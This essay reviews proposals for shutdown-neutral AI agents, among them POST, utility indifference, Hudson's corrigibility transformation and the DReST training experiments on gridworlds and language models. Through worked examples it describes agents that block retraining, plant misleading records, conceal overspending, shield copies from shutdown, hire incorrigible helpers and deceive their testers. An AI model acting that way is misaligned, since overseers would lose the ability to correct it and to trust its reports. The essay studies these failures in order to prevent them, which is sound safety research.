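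A coding agent starts programs constantly, so a large penalty for each one would make the agent useless. Engineers would want to penalize only the programs that affect shutdown, but such a program may look ordinary, like a backup job or a filter on a progress report. They would again have to define what counts as manipulation.

### A counterfactual rule for neutral agents

Causal decision theory doesn't remove this incentive, just as it didn't in Evidence of Power. Engineers would have to change how the agent conditions on the length of its life. One possible rule, which is not in Thornley's paper, works as follows. For each possible length of life, the agent calculates what it would earn at that length in each situation it might actually be in, then averages over those situations.

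In the coin example, a life of length 3 would earn $2 after heads and $5 after tails, for an average of $3.50. A life of length 2 would earn $2. The sum is $5.50 with or without the robot, so any cost is enough to stop the agent from building it, as with the counterfactual version of utility indifference. The agent also gains nothing from the device that presses after heads.

The counterfactual rule also stops the earlier agent from resisting because survival would be a sign of strength. That agent was equally likely to be strong or weak, and conditioning gave sums of 8 for Allow and 9.2 for Resist. Under the counterfactual rule, the long life is worth (11 + 3)/2 = 7 if the agent allows shutdown and (10 + 2)/2 = 6 if it resists. The sums are now 8 for Allow and 6 for Resist, so the agent allows shutdown.

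But the agent would then violate Neutrality, which requires it to build the robot when the robot is free. If the agent kept POSL and still ranked same-length lotteries by expected dollars, it would have to violate ILPACS, so engineers might have to counteract the effects of ordinary training for competence.

Engineers would also find the counterfactual rule harder to test. A lottery lists what might happen, and the trajectory ⟨1, 1, shutdown⟩ doesn't record what the agent would have earned at timestep 3 if it had not been shut down. Two choices can produce the same lottery and still differ under the rule, so watching the agent choose between lotteries wouldn't show whether it had learned the rule. To test that, engineers would need to know how the agent thinks the world works.

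Even with that knowledge, the question the agent faces may have no clear answer. If people shut an agent down because they caught it stealing, what it would have earned had they left it running depends on why they would have done so. They might not have noticed the theft, or they might have noticed and not minded. An agent that imagines the second case will expect to go on stealing undisturbed, and will plan accordingly.

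## Scoring the designs against the corrigibility criteria

An agent that never touches its shutdown button can still refuse retraining, mislead its operators, or hand its work to a program that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues wanted to rule all of this out. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At the least, it must

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
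- not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

They suggest that failure to make agents corrigible is reason enough to give up on a project.

For their mathematical model, they drew up a separate list of requirements on the agent's utility function. The function must

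1. give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button
2. give it no reason to prevent a press
3. give it no reason to cause a press
4. give it a reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise lead it to maximize the utility function for ordinary work.

"Corrigibility" concludes that its own proposal, utility indifference, meets requirement 1, but meets requirement 5 only in an undesirable way. The proposal fails requirements 2 and 3 because the agent "manages the news", and it fails requirement 4 entirely.

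### Why Thornley asks for less

Thornley's three-part shutdown problem includes requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5 but not 4. Thornley notes that corrigibility also covers repairing the button and accepting modification, and continuing to do both while creating other agents. He later explained his narrower focus by citing *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024), a forum post by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto.

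Hudson argues that requirement 2 alone is the most useful definition of corrigibility. It is the only one that is *anti-natural*, meaning that designers can't straightforwardly express it as a ranking of end states. The other requirements drop out one by one:

- Requirement 5 only states that the agent has some goal.
- Requirement 1 follows from requirement 2 once people have set up a channel for shutdown.
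- Requirement 3 concerns usefulness and goes too far, because people would sometimes like an agent to get them to switch it off.
- Requirement 4 belongs to *safe exploration*, the problem of keeping an agent from doing irreversible harm.

Hudson agrees that creating an incorrigible agent would be disastrous, but so would steering an asteroid into the Earth or starting a nuclear war, and those aren't failures of corrigibility. Designers could deal with all such disasters together by making the agent's goal favour low-impact, reversible outcomes.

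Requirement 1 doesn't follow as easily as Hudson suggests, since a POST-agent can leave its button alone and then ignore the signal. The comparison with asteroids also favors the design too much, because hardly any job requires moving an asteroid, while many jobs go faster with a helper, and starting one usually looks harmless and reversible. Hudson also concedes that no method for safe exploration is ready to use.

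### Retraining an agent while it runs

Hudson treats changing an agent's goal as equivalent to shutting the agent down and replacing it. For a POST-agent, the two differ if the agent keeps running after its goal is changed, because the change doesn't affect the length of its trajectory.

Suppose an agent makes three paperclips per timestep, and after timestep 1 people will retrain it to make staples. It can block the retraining by giving up one paperclip at timestep 1. Its chance of being shut down after one, two or three timesteps is the same either way. The table uses invented figures to show its total paperclips.

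| Action | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept retraining | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Block it | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |

POST gives the agent no reason to accept retraining. A neutral+ agent with equal weights blocks it, even if that takes almost everything the agent makes at timestep 1. If blocking took no resources, Neutrality alone would require the agent to block.

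The obvious reply is to shut the agent down first. Thornley relies on this when he argues that engineers need to get only POST right on the first critical try, and can then correct the agent's other preferences as often as they like. Resisting shutdown would only make a longer life more likely, and a neutral agent won't give anything up for that.

This works if the agent doesn't value what happens after it shuts down. Suppose the agent does value this, and expects to make 20 more paperclips after a restart if people leave its goal alone. It will then give up one paperclip before shutdown to plant records suggesting that its goal needs no correction. This plan gains the agent a net 19 paperclips at every trajectory length, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose it.

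Engineers could instead count every update as a shutdown when they define trajectory length. But an agent updated every night would then have no reason to work on anything that only brings benefits the next day, unless it valued work done after the update. If it did value that work, it would again care which goal people gave it.

Utility indifference handles retraining better, provided that the correction term covers the update. In the three-timestep life, the agent loses 6 paperclips by accepting the update. With a correction worth 6, accepting is worth 9 and blocking is worth 8, so the agent accepts. A shutdown-seeking agent judges an update by how soon the agent will be shut down. If people will switch it off when it finishes its job, and the update would make the job take 50 timesteps longer, the agent will spend up to 50 timesteps preventing the update.

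*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a design for making agents accept updates. Engineers let the agent reject any update without penalty. For each action, they estimate how well the agent would achieve its original goal if it took that action and rejected the update. The agent's reward is that estimate, whether or not it rejects the update, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent cares only about its immediate reward. The table applies this design to the three-timestep life, with a bonus of 0.1.

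| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work normally and reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Work normally and accept updates | 3 | 9.1 |
| Block the signal and reject updates | 8 | 8 |
| Block the signal and accept updates | 8 | 8.1 |

The free option makes blocking the signal pointless, and the bonus gives the agent a reason not to use that option. Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to disable tiles that sent improper shutdown commands but leave the proper ones alone. It usually did this with the transformed reward but almost never with the four alternatives, one of which hard-coded it to accept proper updates. In the other, where updates changed which fruit the agent picked, a large reward for being updated also worked fairly well.

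The transformed agent shares a weakness with utility indifference. Its reward is calculated as if it rejects updates, so it has no reason to use resources to keep the update channel working.

### Deception

Under Neutrality, a POST-agent won't give anything up to tell a lie that would only delay its shutdown. But people can respond to bad behaviour in ways other than shutting the agent down, and it may gain by lying to avoid those responses.

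Suppose an agent that makes four paperclips per timestep has overspent its budget. It can hide this by giving up half a paperclip at timestep 1. If people find out, they may press the button, or they may cut the budget so that the agent makes only two paperclips at timestep 2. These figures are invented too.

| Action and response | Length 1 | Length 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reveal, and people probably press the button | 4 | 8 | 12 |
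| Reveal, and people cut the budget | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Conceal | 3.5 | 7.5 | 11 |

A neutral+ agent with equal weights is honest if it expects shutdown and lies if it expects a smaller budget. This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct small faults without switching the agent off, because the agent has more reason to deceive people when it expects the milder response.

Neutrality also doesn't require the agent to give anything up for honesty. Suppose that sending an accurate report, rather than a standard message that all is well, would reduce the agent's output by a tenth of a paperclip. If the choice has no other effect on its output, the agent sends the standard message.

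Soares and colleagues distrust the natural remedy for deception, which is to penalize it. An agent that knows its programmers meant to give it another goal has an incentive to convince them that they succeeded. A penalty doesn't remove that incentive, so the agent looks for ways to influence their beliefs that don't count as deception. Soares and colleagues compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. POST removes the incentive to delay shutdown, so a weak penalty can help prevent lies told for that purpose. The researchers' objection still applies to lies that protect the agent's budget or its goal.

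In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives separate terms to deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact, and ranks them all above the task. Nayebi claims this is the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. Engineers would still have to teach a trained agent what truthfulness means.

Hudson would also leave the problem of manipulation to safe exploration, because manipulation would have drastic and permanent effects. In the comments on *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a reader asked how anyone could tell from the physical universe in 100 years whether he had been manipulated in 2032. Hudson replied that the right tools for making an AI's actions low-impact and reversible don't exist yet, but that people could use them in the short term while working towards a fully aligned AI. The question is serious because a successful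 lie and an honest argument may lead to the same end state.

Utility indifference removes only the gains that come from changing whether someone presses the button, so the agent will still lie to get more work done. A shutdown-seeking agent will tell any lie that gets it switched off sooner.

### Copies and hired helpers

Thornley expects a neutral agent to get helpers by copying itself, because building a capable agent that isn't neutral would be difficult to do and easy to notice. But a copy is neutral only about its own shutdown. Suppose A and B are copies that each make three paperclips per timestep, and both value paperclips regardless of who makes them. People plan to shut down B after timestep 1, and A can prevent this by giving up one paperclip, which is fewer than the three B would make in another timestep. Thornley's paper does not include this calculation.

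| A's action | Total if A's life has length 1 | Total if A's life has length 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let people stop B | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Protect B | 5 | 11 | 16 |

With equal weights, A protects B because A treats B's shutdown like a machine breakdown, which reduces output without changing the length of A's own life. B has the same reason to protect A, so the agents may defend each other even though neither would ever defend itself.

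People can prevent this by making one signal stop every copy. B then always shuts down when A does, and A won't give up a paperclip to delay the shutdown. But people can no longer stop one faulty copy and leave the rest running. The fix also requires A to place no value on paperclips that a surviving copy might make after the signal.

Using an existing model as a helper is easier than making a copy, and people are less likely to notice it. An agent with internet access can send work to another company's model, which already follows instructions, and the request may look like ordinary web traffic. If the outside model makes five paperclips per timestep and a copy makes four, Neutrality requires the agent to use the outside model, whether or not anyone can shut that model down.

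The agent may even prefer a helper that resists shutdown. Suppose it can choose between two outside models that each make five paperclips per timestep, but people will stop the cooperative one after timestep 1 with probability 0.5. Over two timesteps, the cooperative model makes 7.5 paperclips on average, while the one that resists makes 10. The two do equally well if the agent runs for only one timestep, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose the one that resists.

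These cases match two reasons Hudson gives for a corrigible agent to create an incorrigible one. Corrigible helpers may take more resources to make, and they may be less useful because people can change their goals. Hudson's remedy penalizes agents for creating incorrigible agents. It also lets each agent reject updates to the agents it creates, and to any agents those create in turn. To update a helper, people then need approval from the helper and from every agent in the chain that led to its creation, and each of them has the same small incentive to agree.

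The proof assumes a known set of actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson warns that the more performance an agent loses by avoiding those actions, the more it will give up to escape the definition on a technicality. Hiring an existing incorrigible model might be one such technicality, since the agent wouldn't have created it. A list of approved models would be a more direct safeguard, and people could enforce it without relying on the agent's preferences.

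### The scores

Each design in the table includes the improvements described so far, such as a counterfactual correction for utility indifference. The rows combine the four marks of corrigibility with the five requirements.

| Criterion | POST-agent | Utility indifference | Shutdown-seeking agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuts down after a press | Met if engineers also train it to stop, or hardware stops it and it places no value on later work | Met: its shutdown utility function takes over | Met if it values being off, and not just the signal |
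| Doesn't prevent a press | Met if ReSIC is true and advance commitments are expensive | Met if the correction is counterfactual and interference hinders its work | Met if it doesn't expect a restart |
| Doesn't cause a press | Met if SeSIC is true and advance commitments are expensive | Met under the same conditions as for preventing a press | Failed: causing a press is its aim |
| Accepts modification | Met if people shut it down first and it doesn't value what follows | Met if the correction covers the update | Met if the update doesn't delay shutdown |
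| Doesn't deceive | Not addressed, except for lies that only delay or hasten shutdown | Not addressed, except for lies about the press | Failed: lies can get it shut down sooner |
| Repairs safety measures | Met if engineers train maintenance as a separate goal | Met if a penalty for failure makes repair worthwhile | Met if repair is the fastest route to shutdown |
| Keeps other agents correctable | Failed: it loses output when people stop its helpers | Failed: it gives up nothing to make helpers obey | Failed: it has no stake in what they do after it is off |
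| Otherwise does its job | Met if its weights and same-length preferences are suitable | Met, but it works as if nobody will press the button | Met if people control shutdown and check the work |

Most of the entries for POST-agents depend on conditions that POST doesn't supply. Hudson also objects to the last one, arguing that a POST-agent's choices can depend heavily on what would happen in very unlikely cases, which can make it perform badly or resist correction.

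### If shutdown itself is secure

If people could always stop the agent by pressing the button, they would have less need for it to accept retraining while it runs, because they could stop it and then retrain it or build a replacement. They also wouldn't need it to repair the button, since a secure button is one that other people or machines already maintain.

Honesty would still matter, because people have to know when to press the shutdown button. If an agent hides nine out of ten coming disasters from them, they can use even a perfect button to prevent at most one in ten. Hudson cites two further requirements from Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. An agent should keep people informed enough to request shutdown whenever it would help, and people should be able to shut it down without causing harm. Under Hudson's transformation, as under POST, whether the agent meets these requirements depends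 on its original goal.

Shutting down an agent doesn't stop other models it has delegated work to, and people may not know that those models are involved. Even if each one has a working shutdown button, someone has to find them all. If an agent has made 1,000 copies of itself and people independently overlook each copy with probability 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one keeps running.

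Some harms would remain even if the agent were honest and worked alone. Hudson notes that the agent may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it, and that a society could come to depend on AI systems so heavily that shutting them down would be worse than leaving them on. If their work were also beyond human understanding, people wouldn't know what to retrain them to do.

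## Whether the difficulty is solved or moved

POST removes an agent's reason to influence its shutdown button, but if its own requirements are as hard to meet as the old ones, the difficulty has only moved. Without POST, engineers have to align an agent fully, give it a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown, or make it value shutting down and staying on exactly equally. POST instead requires them to create preference gaps reliably in training, keep the agent useful despite the gaps, and ensure that a capable agent doesn't close the gaps itself.

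### A simpler target for training

Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case full alignment and a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown both fail. He gives four reasons why they might:

- engineers may reward the wrong behaviour
- the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards
- engineers can't check which lesson it has learned
- the agent may start working against them partway through training.

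He thinks complexity contributes a lot to all four. An aversion to resisting shutdown is complex because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. An agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not. Engineers training for POST don't have to draw this distinction. They only have to get the agent to choose at random between lives of different lengths, and they can measure those lengths directly.

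Small errors also seem to do less harm in a POST-agent than in a utility-indifference agent. A utility-indifference agent whose correction term is slightly too high has a reason to get its button pressed. A POST-agent that picks the longer life 70% of the time instead of 50% lacks a preference under Thornley's definition, because it still chooses at random.

A common worry about alignment is that a misaligned agent able to resist shutdown won't let engineers try again. Thornley answers that only POST has to be right on the first critical try.

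But an agent that values what happens after it shuts down may sabotage the correction, as in the earlier example of the planted records. Engineers could train away that value using choices that differ only in what happens after shutdown, but this too has to work on the first try.

### Rewarding random choice

Ordinary training tends to produce fixed choices, because an agent that can always tell what situation it is in can do as well as possible by taking the same action each time that situation arises. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a reward that favours variety, called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment many times, gets less reward for repeating a trajectory length, and can't remember which lengths it chose before.

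On attempt i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λᵈ × c/m, where d = a − (i − 1)/k.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most coins the agent could collect in a life of the chosen length. A long life full of coins therefore earns no more reward than a short life with few.

The table shows the total reward over 32 attempts for an agent that always collects as much as it can, with two available lengths and λ = 0.9. These totals are not in the published papers.

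| How the agent chooses a length | Total reward |
| --- | --- |
| Always the same one | 15.9 |
| At random, with equal chances | 32.7 |
| Strictly alternating | 32.9 |
| One length 16 times, then the other 16 times | 36.9 |

An agent that remembered its earlier choices could earn more reward by following a fixed pattern than by choosing at random, so engineers have to hide those choices from it during training. Deployed agents often have a memory, and this training doesn't show how they would choose with one.

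Thornley and colleagues proved that an agent without such a memory maximises DReST reward only if it chooses evenly between lengths and collects as much as it can at each. They then trained simple agents in a single *gridworld*, a small grid where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned both behaviours.

### Results in larger models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether this behaviour carries over to new environments. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 others. No test grid was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid.

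They measured how evenly an agent chooses between lengths with a neutrality score,

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l. With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. They also measured *Usefulness*, the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, counting only coins available at the length it chose.

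| Agent | Neutrality score | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents' higher Usefulness surprised the researchers, who suggest that choosing at random kept these agents from memorizing the training grids. The agents trained with ordinary reward did better than the DReST agents on the training grids and worse on the new ones.

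A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted on LessWrong, reports training two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a short life and a long one, with a better and a worse result for each. On new kinds of task, DReST training lowered Qwen's average probability of choosing a long life from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost always chose the better result for whichever length they picked.

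In the most relevant test, the models faced choices like the one between Allow and Resist. In one prompt, the model is writing a speech for a mayor and can spend time changing when it is likely to be shut down.

| Option | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the chances alone | 4 | 9 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Influence shutdown | 3 | 8 | 70% | 6.5 |

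A neutral agent never changes the chances of shutdown, because doing so loses it a point whether the trajectory is short or long. The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, so this tested whether POST training leads to Neutrality, as Thornley predicts.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
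| Qwen before training | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen after training | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama after training | 0.227 | 0.0% |

This supports Thornley's prediction, since both models moved towards Neutrality without training on such choices. But neither became fully Neutral. If Qwen had ten separate opportunities to influence its shutdown and took each with probability 0.297, it would have a 97% chance of taking at least one.

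Developers could make a model always pick its most likely answer, which would cut Qwen's rate to 0.6%. But the model would then stop choosing at random between lengths, so it would no longer satisfy the behavioural definition of POST. That may be acceptable after training, if Thornley is right that deployed agents choose only between same-length lotteries.

The results for Llama before training suggest that random choice isn't enough to keep a model from influencing shutdown. Llama already chose between lengths somewhat randomly, so by Thornley's definition it often lacked a preference. Yet influencing shutdown was its most likely choice on more than half the prompts. Llama was also generally less competent before training, so it may have failed the other conditions Thornley uses to derive Neutrality.

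In control tests where influencing shutdown improved the score at both lengths, a neutral agent should have influenced it. Qwen favoured doing so, but Llama was reluctant. Llama may therefore have learned something closer to an aversion to influencing shutdown than to Neutrality. This aversion would be reassuring if it held in other settings, but POST was meant to make it unnecessary.

### What the experiments leave out

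The prompts specified exactly how each action would affect the models' chance of shutdown and their score. A deployed agent would have to work this out for itself, and might not recognize that an action such as reassuring an operator affects when it is shut down. In an earlier test by Cullen and colleagues, a small language model could gain more expected reward by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%, but a model choosing between two options at random would do so about half the time.

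The researchers acknowledge that their agents and environments are simple. They also haven't tested the claim that POST is easier to instil robustly than alignment. To test it, engineers could train one group of models for POST and give another the same amount of training against resisting shutdown, then compare the groups in unfamiliar situations. So far, the experiments show only that engineers can train for POST in simple settings.

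The experiments also don't show whether POST survives later training. The gridworld agents trained with ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality, so retraining a POST-agent in the ordinary way may give it preferences about trajectory length again. Engineers would then have to instill POST successfully after every such retraining.

### The performance that Usefulness hides

Thorstad argues that POST training imposes a high safety tax. In his gridworld, described earlier, a button extends the agent's life from two timesteps to five, and a neutral agent presses it only half the time, no matter how much the second coin is worth.

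The table adds invented values to this example. The first coin is worth 1, and the agent can collect the second coin only in the longer life.

| Value of the second coin | Always chooses the longer life | Neutral agent, on average | Always chooses the shorter life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 99 | 100 | 50.5 | 1 |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 1 |

All three agents have a Usefulness of 1 in every row. The measure divides what an agent collects by the most it could have collected in a life of the length it chose, so an agent with one coin gets the same score as an agent with 10,000. Cullen and colleagues chose this measure because an agent that maximized its coins would have to prefer the longer life and so violate POST. They acknowledge that it differs from everyday usefulness.

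Thorstad is right that the loss in coins has no upper bound. But the loss can't exceed half of what an ordinary agent collects when there are two equally likely lengths, or nine-tenths when there are ten.

Thornley defends the design's usefulness by arguing that deployed agents will face uncertain outcomes, where a neutral+ agent can still make long-term investments. This doesn't answer Thorstad when the agent can increase its chance of a longer life. Suppose the second coin is worth 99, and pressing the button raises the chance of the longer life from 1% to 99%. Pressing takes time, so if the agent presses and its life turns out to be short, it misses the first coin.

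A neutral agent never presses the button, because by pressing it would gain nothing in the longer life and lose a coin in the shorter one. It collects about 2 on average, while an agent that presses collects about 99. In this uncertain version, the neutral agent does much worse than the one that chose at random and averaged 50.5.

The user can reply that an agent shouldn't decide how long it runs. If the extra time is worth having, people can press the button themselves. But they have to know the agent needs more time, and a neutral agent won't give up even a moment of work to ask for it.

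Engineers could reduce this loss by defining shutdown narrowly, as Thornley does when he counts only the receipt of a specific signal. An agent could then renew an expiring server rental, because running out of server time wouldn't count as shutdown. But if people tried to stop the agent by letting the rental lapse, the agent would have a reason to renew it against their wishes. A broader definition would let POST protect more ways of stopping the agent, but it would also reduce performance more.

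### Work or Steal

In the earlier Work or Steal example, a neutral agent steals $2 instead of earning $1, although this raises its chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. The agent would still steal even if stealing brought in only $1.01. Its user would then lose about $98 on average, because the agent would usually be shut down before it could earn another $100.

Thornley first replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes make choices people don't like. That's true, but it doesn't excuse this choice, because here neutrality makes the agent behave worse. The threat of shutdown would deter an ordinary agent with the same goal.

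His next reply is that the damage is limited because people can still shut the agent down. This is an important advantage over an agent that steals and then resists shutdown. But shutdown limits only later harm, and the agent may do something far more harmful than stealing $2 before anyone can respond.

Thornley's strongest reply is that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid illegal actions. The reply succeeds because the agent doesn't resist shutdown.

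The correction has to be strong enough for later temptations too. If the agent has learned an aversion worth $2 to stealing any amount, it will steal again when it can take more than $3. It may also find something harmful to do that isn't illegal. Engineers would have to keep correcting it, and the values they put in would come steadily closer to what people want. Thornley accepts this and describes the process as iterating towards alignment.

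Alignment is still necessary for good behaviour, but engineers can work on it after deployment as well as before. This makes alignment easier as long as people notice each mistake and can recover from it. It doesn't help with mistakes that the agent hides or that do irreversible harm.

### Whether the gaps would last

Money pumps can exploit some agents with incomplete preferences, as well as agents that violate independence. Suppose an agent prefers mint ice cream with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either of them and pistachio. If it starts with mint with chips, it may swap it for pistachio and then swap the pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than what it started with. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such agents have a reason to close their preference gaps by committing in advance to how they will choose.

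Petersen's theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* give a rule for sequences of choices that lets an agent avoid exploitation by money pumps while keeping its preferences incomplete. Thornley's remedy is *resolute choice*, in which the agent makes a plan and sticks to it. In the ice-cream example, an agent that plans never to end up with plain mint refuses the second swap. Some philosophers object that an agent's preferences shouldn't depend on what it has already turned down. Thornley replies that engineers only need to know whether they can build such an agent, and that it is clearly possible to stick to a plan.

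Resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to its plan, is a good answer to the claim that every agent with preference gaps must close them or lose out. But engineers would need to train it separately, because an agent has to remember its plan to stick to it, and DReST training relies on the agent not remembering its earlier choices.

The argument about commitments is harder to answer. In an invented example, a paperclip-maker will face one of two choices, each with probability 1/2:

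- a long life with 5 paperclips or a short life with 50
- a short life with 5 paperclips or a long life with 50.

The agent has no preference in either case, so it will choose at random and can expect 27.5 paperclips whether its life is short or long. If it commits in advance to taking 50 paperclips whichever choice it gets, it can expect 50 at either length. Neutrality therefore requires it to make the commitment if doing so uses no resources. From then on, it acts as if it preferred 50 paperclips to 5 across different lengths, as an agent without these gaps might.

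But if Thornley is right that a deployed agent chooses only between same-length lotteries, money pumps that rely on preference gaps won't work on a neutral+ agent, because its preferences between those lotteries are complete. The agent can still gain from advance commitments, which is the problem of managing the news, and it can still face money pumps that exploit its violation of independence. Stability therefore depends less on whether the agent will complete its preferences than on whether people can ensure that commitments continue to require a lot of resources.

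### What has become easier

POST and Neutrality make real progress on the problem that the theorems describe. Engineers who use POST no longer need to keep shutdown and survival exactly balanced as the agent's prospects change, or even know what the agent expects from either. They can reward the agent for choosing randomly between trajectory lengths, and the experiments show that models can learn to do this and apply it to new tasks. If the agent also satisfies Neutrality, better prospects in a longer life don't by themselves give it a reason to sacrifice anything to survive.

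Specifying good behaviour is still just as hard. POST doesn't make an agent honest or ensure that it keeps its helpers under control, and engineers can use shutdown to correct those faults only if they find them in time. Retraining gives them more attempts, but they still have to decide what the agent should value.

POST also creates some problems that an ordinary agent doesn't have. A neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to run longer, even to finish valuable work, and the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it from causing harm. Engineers also have to make sure that an agent that learns to choose randomly in training will reliably refuse to sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown in deployment. In the language-model tests, this happened only partly.

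This last problem looks more manageable than full alignment because researchers can give a model simple choices and measure how often it gets them wrong. But a capable agent might recognize the tests and answer as its trainers want. Thornley doubts the first two lines of defence partly for this reason, and such deception could defeat the third as well. If each of the three has a 20% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail 0.8% of the time. POST adds no protection, however, if the same deception defeats them all.
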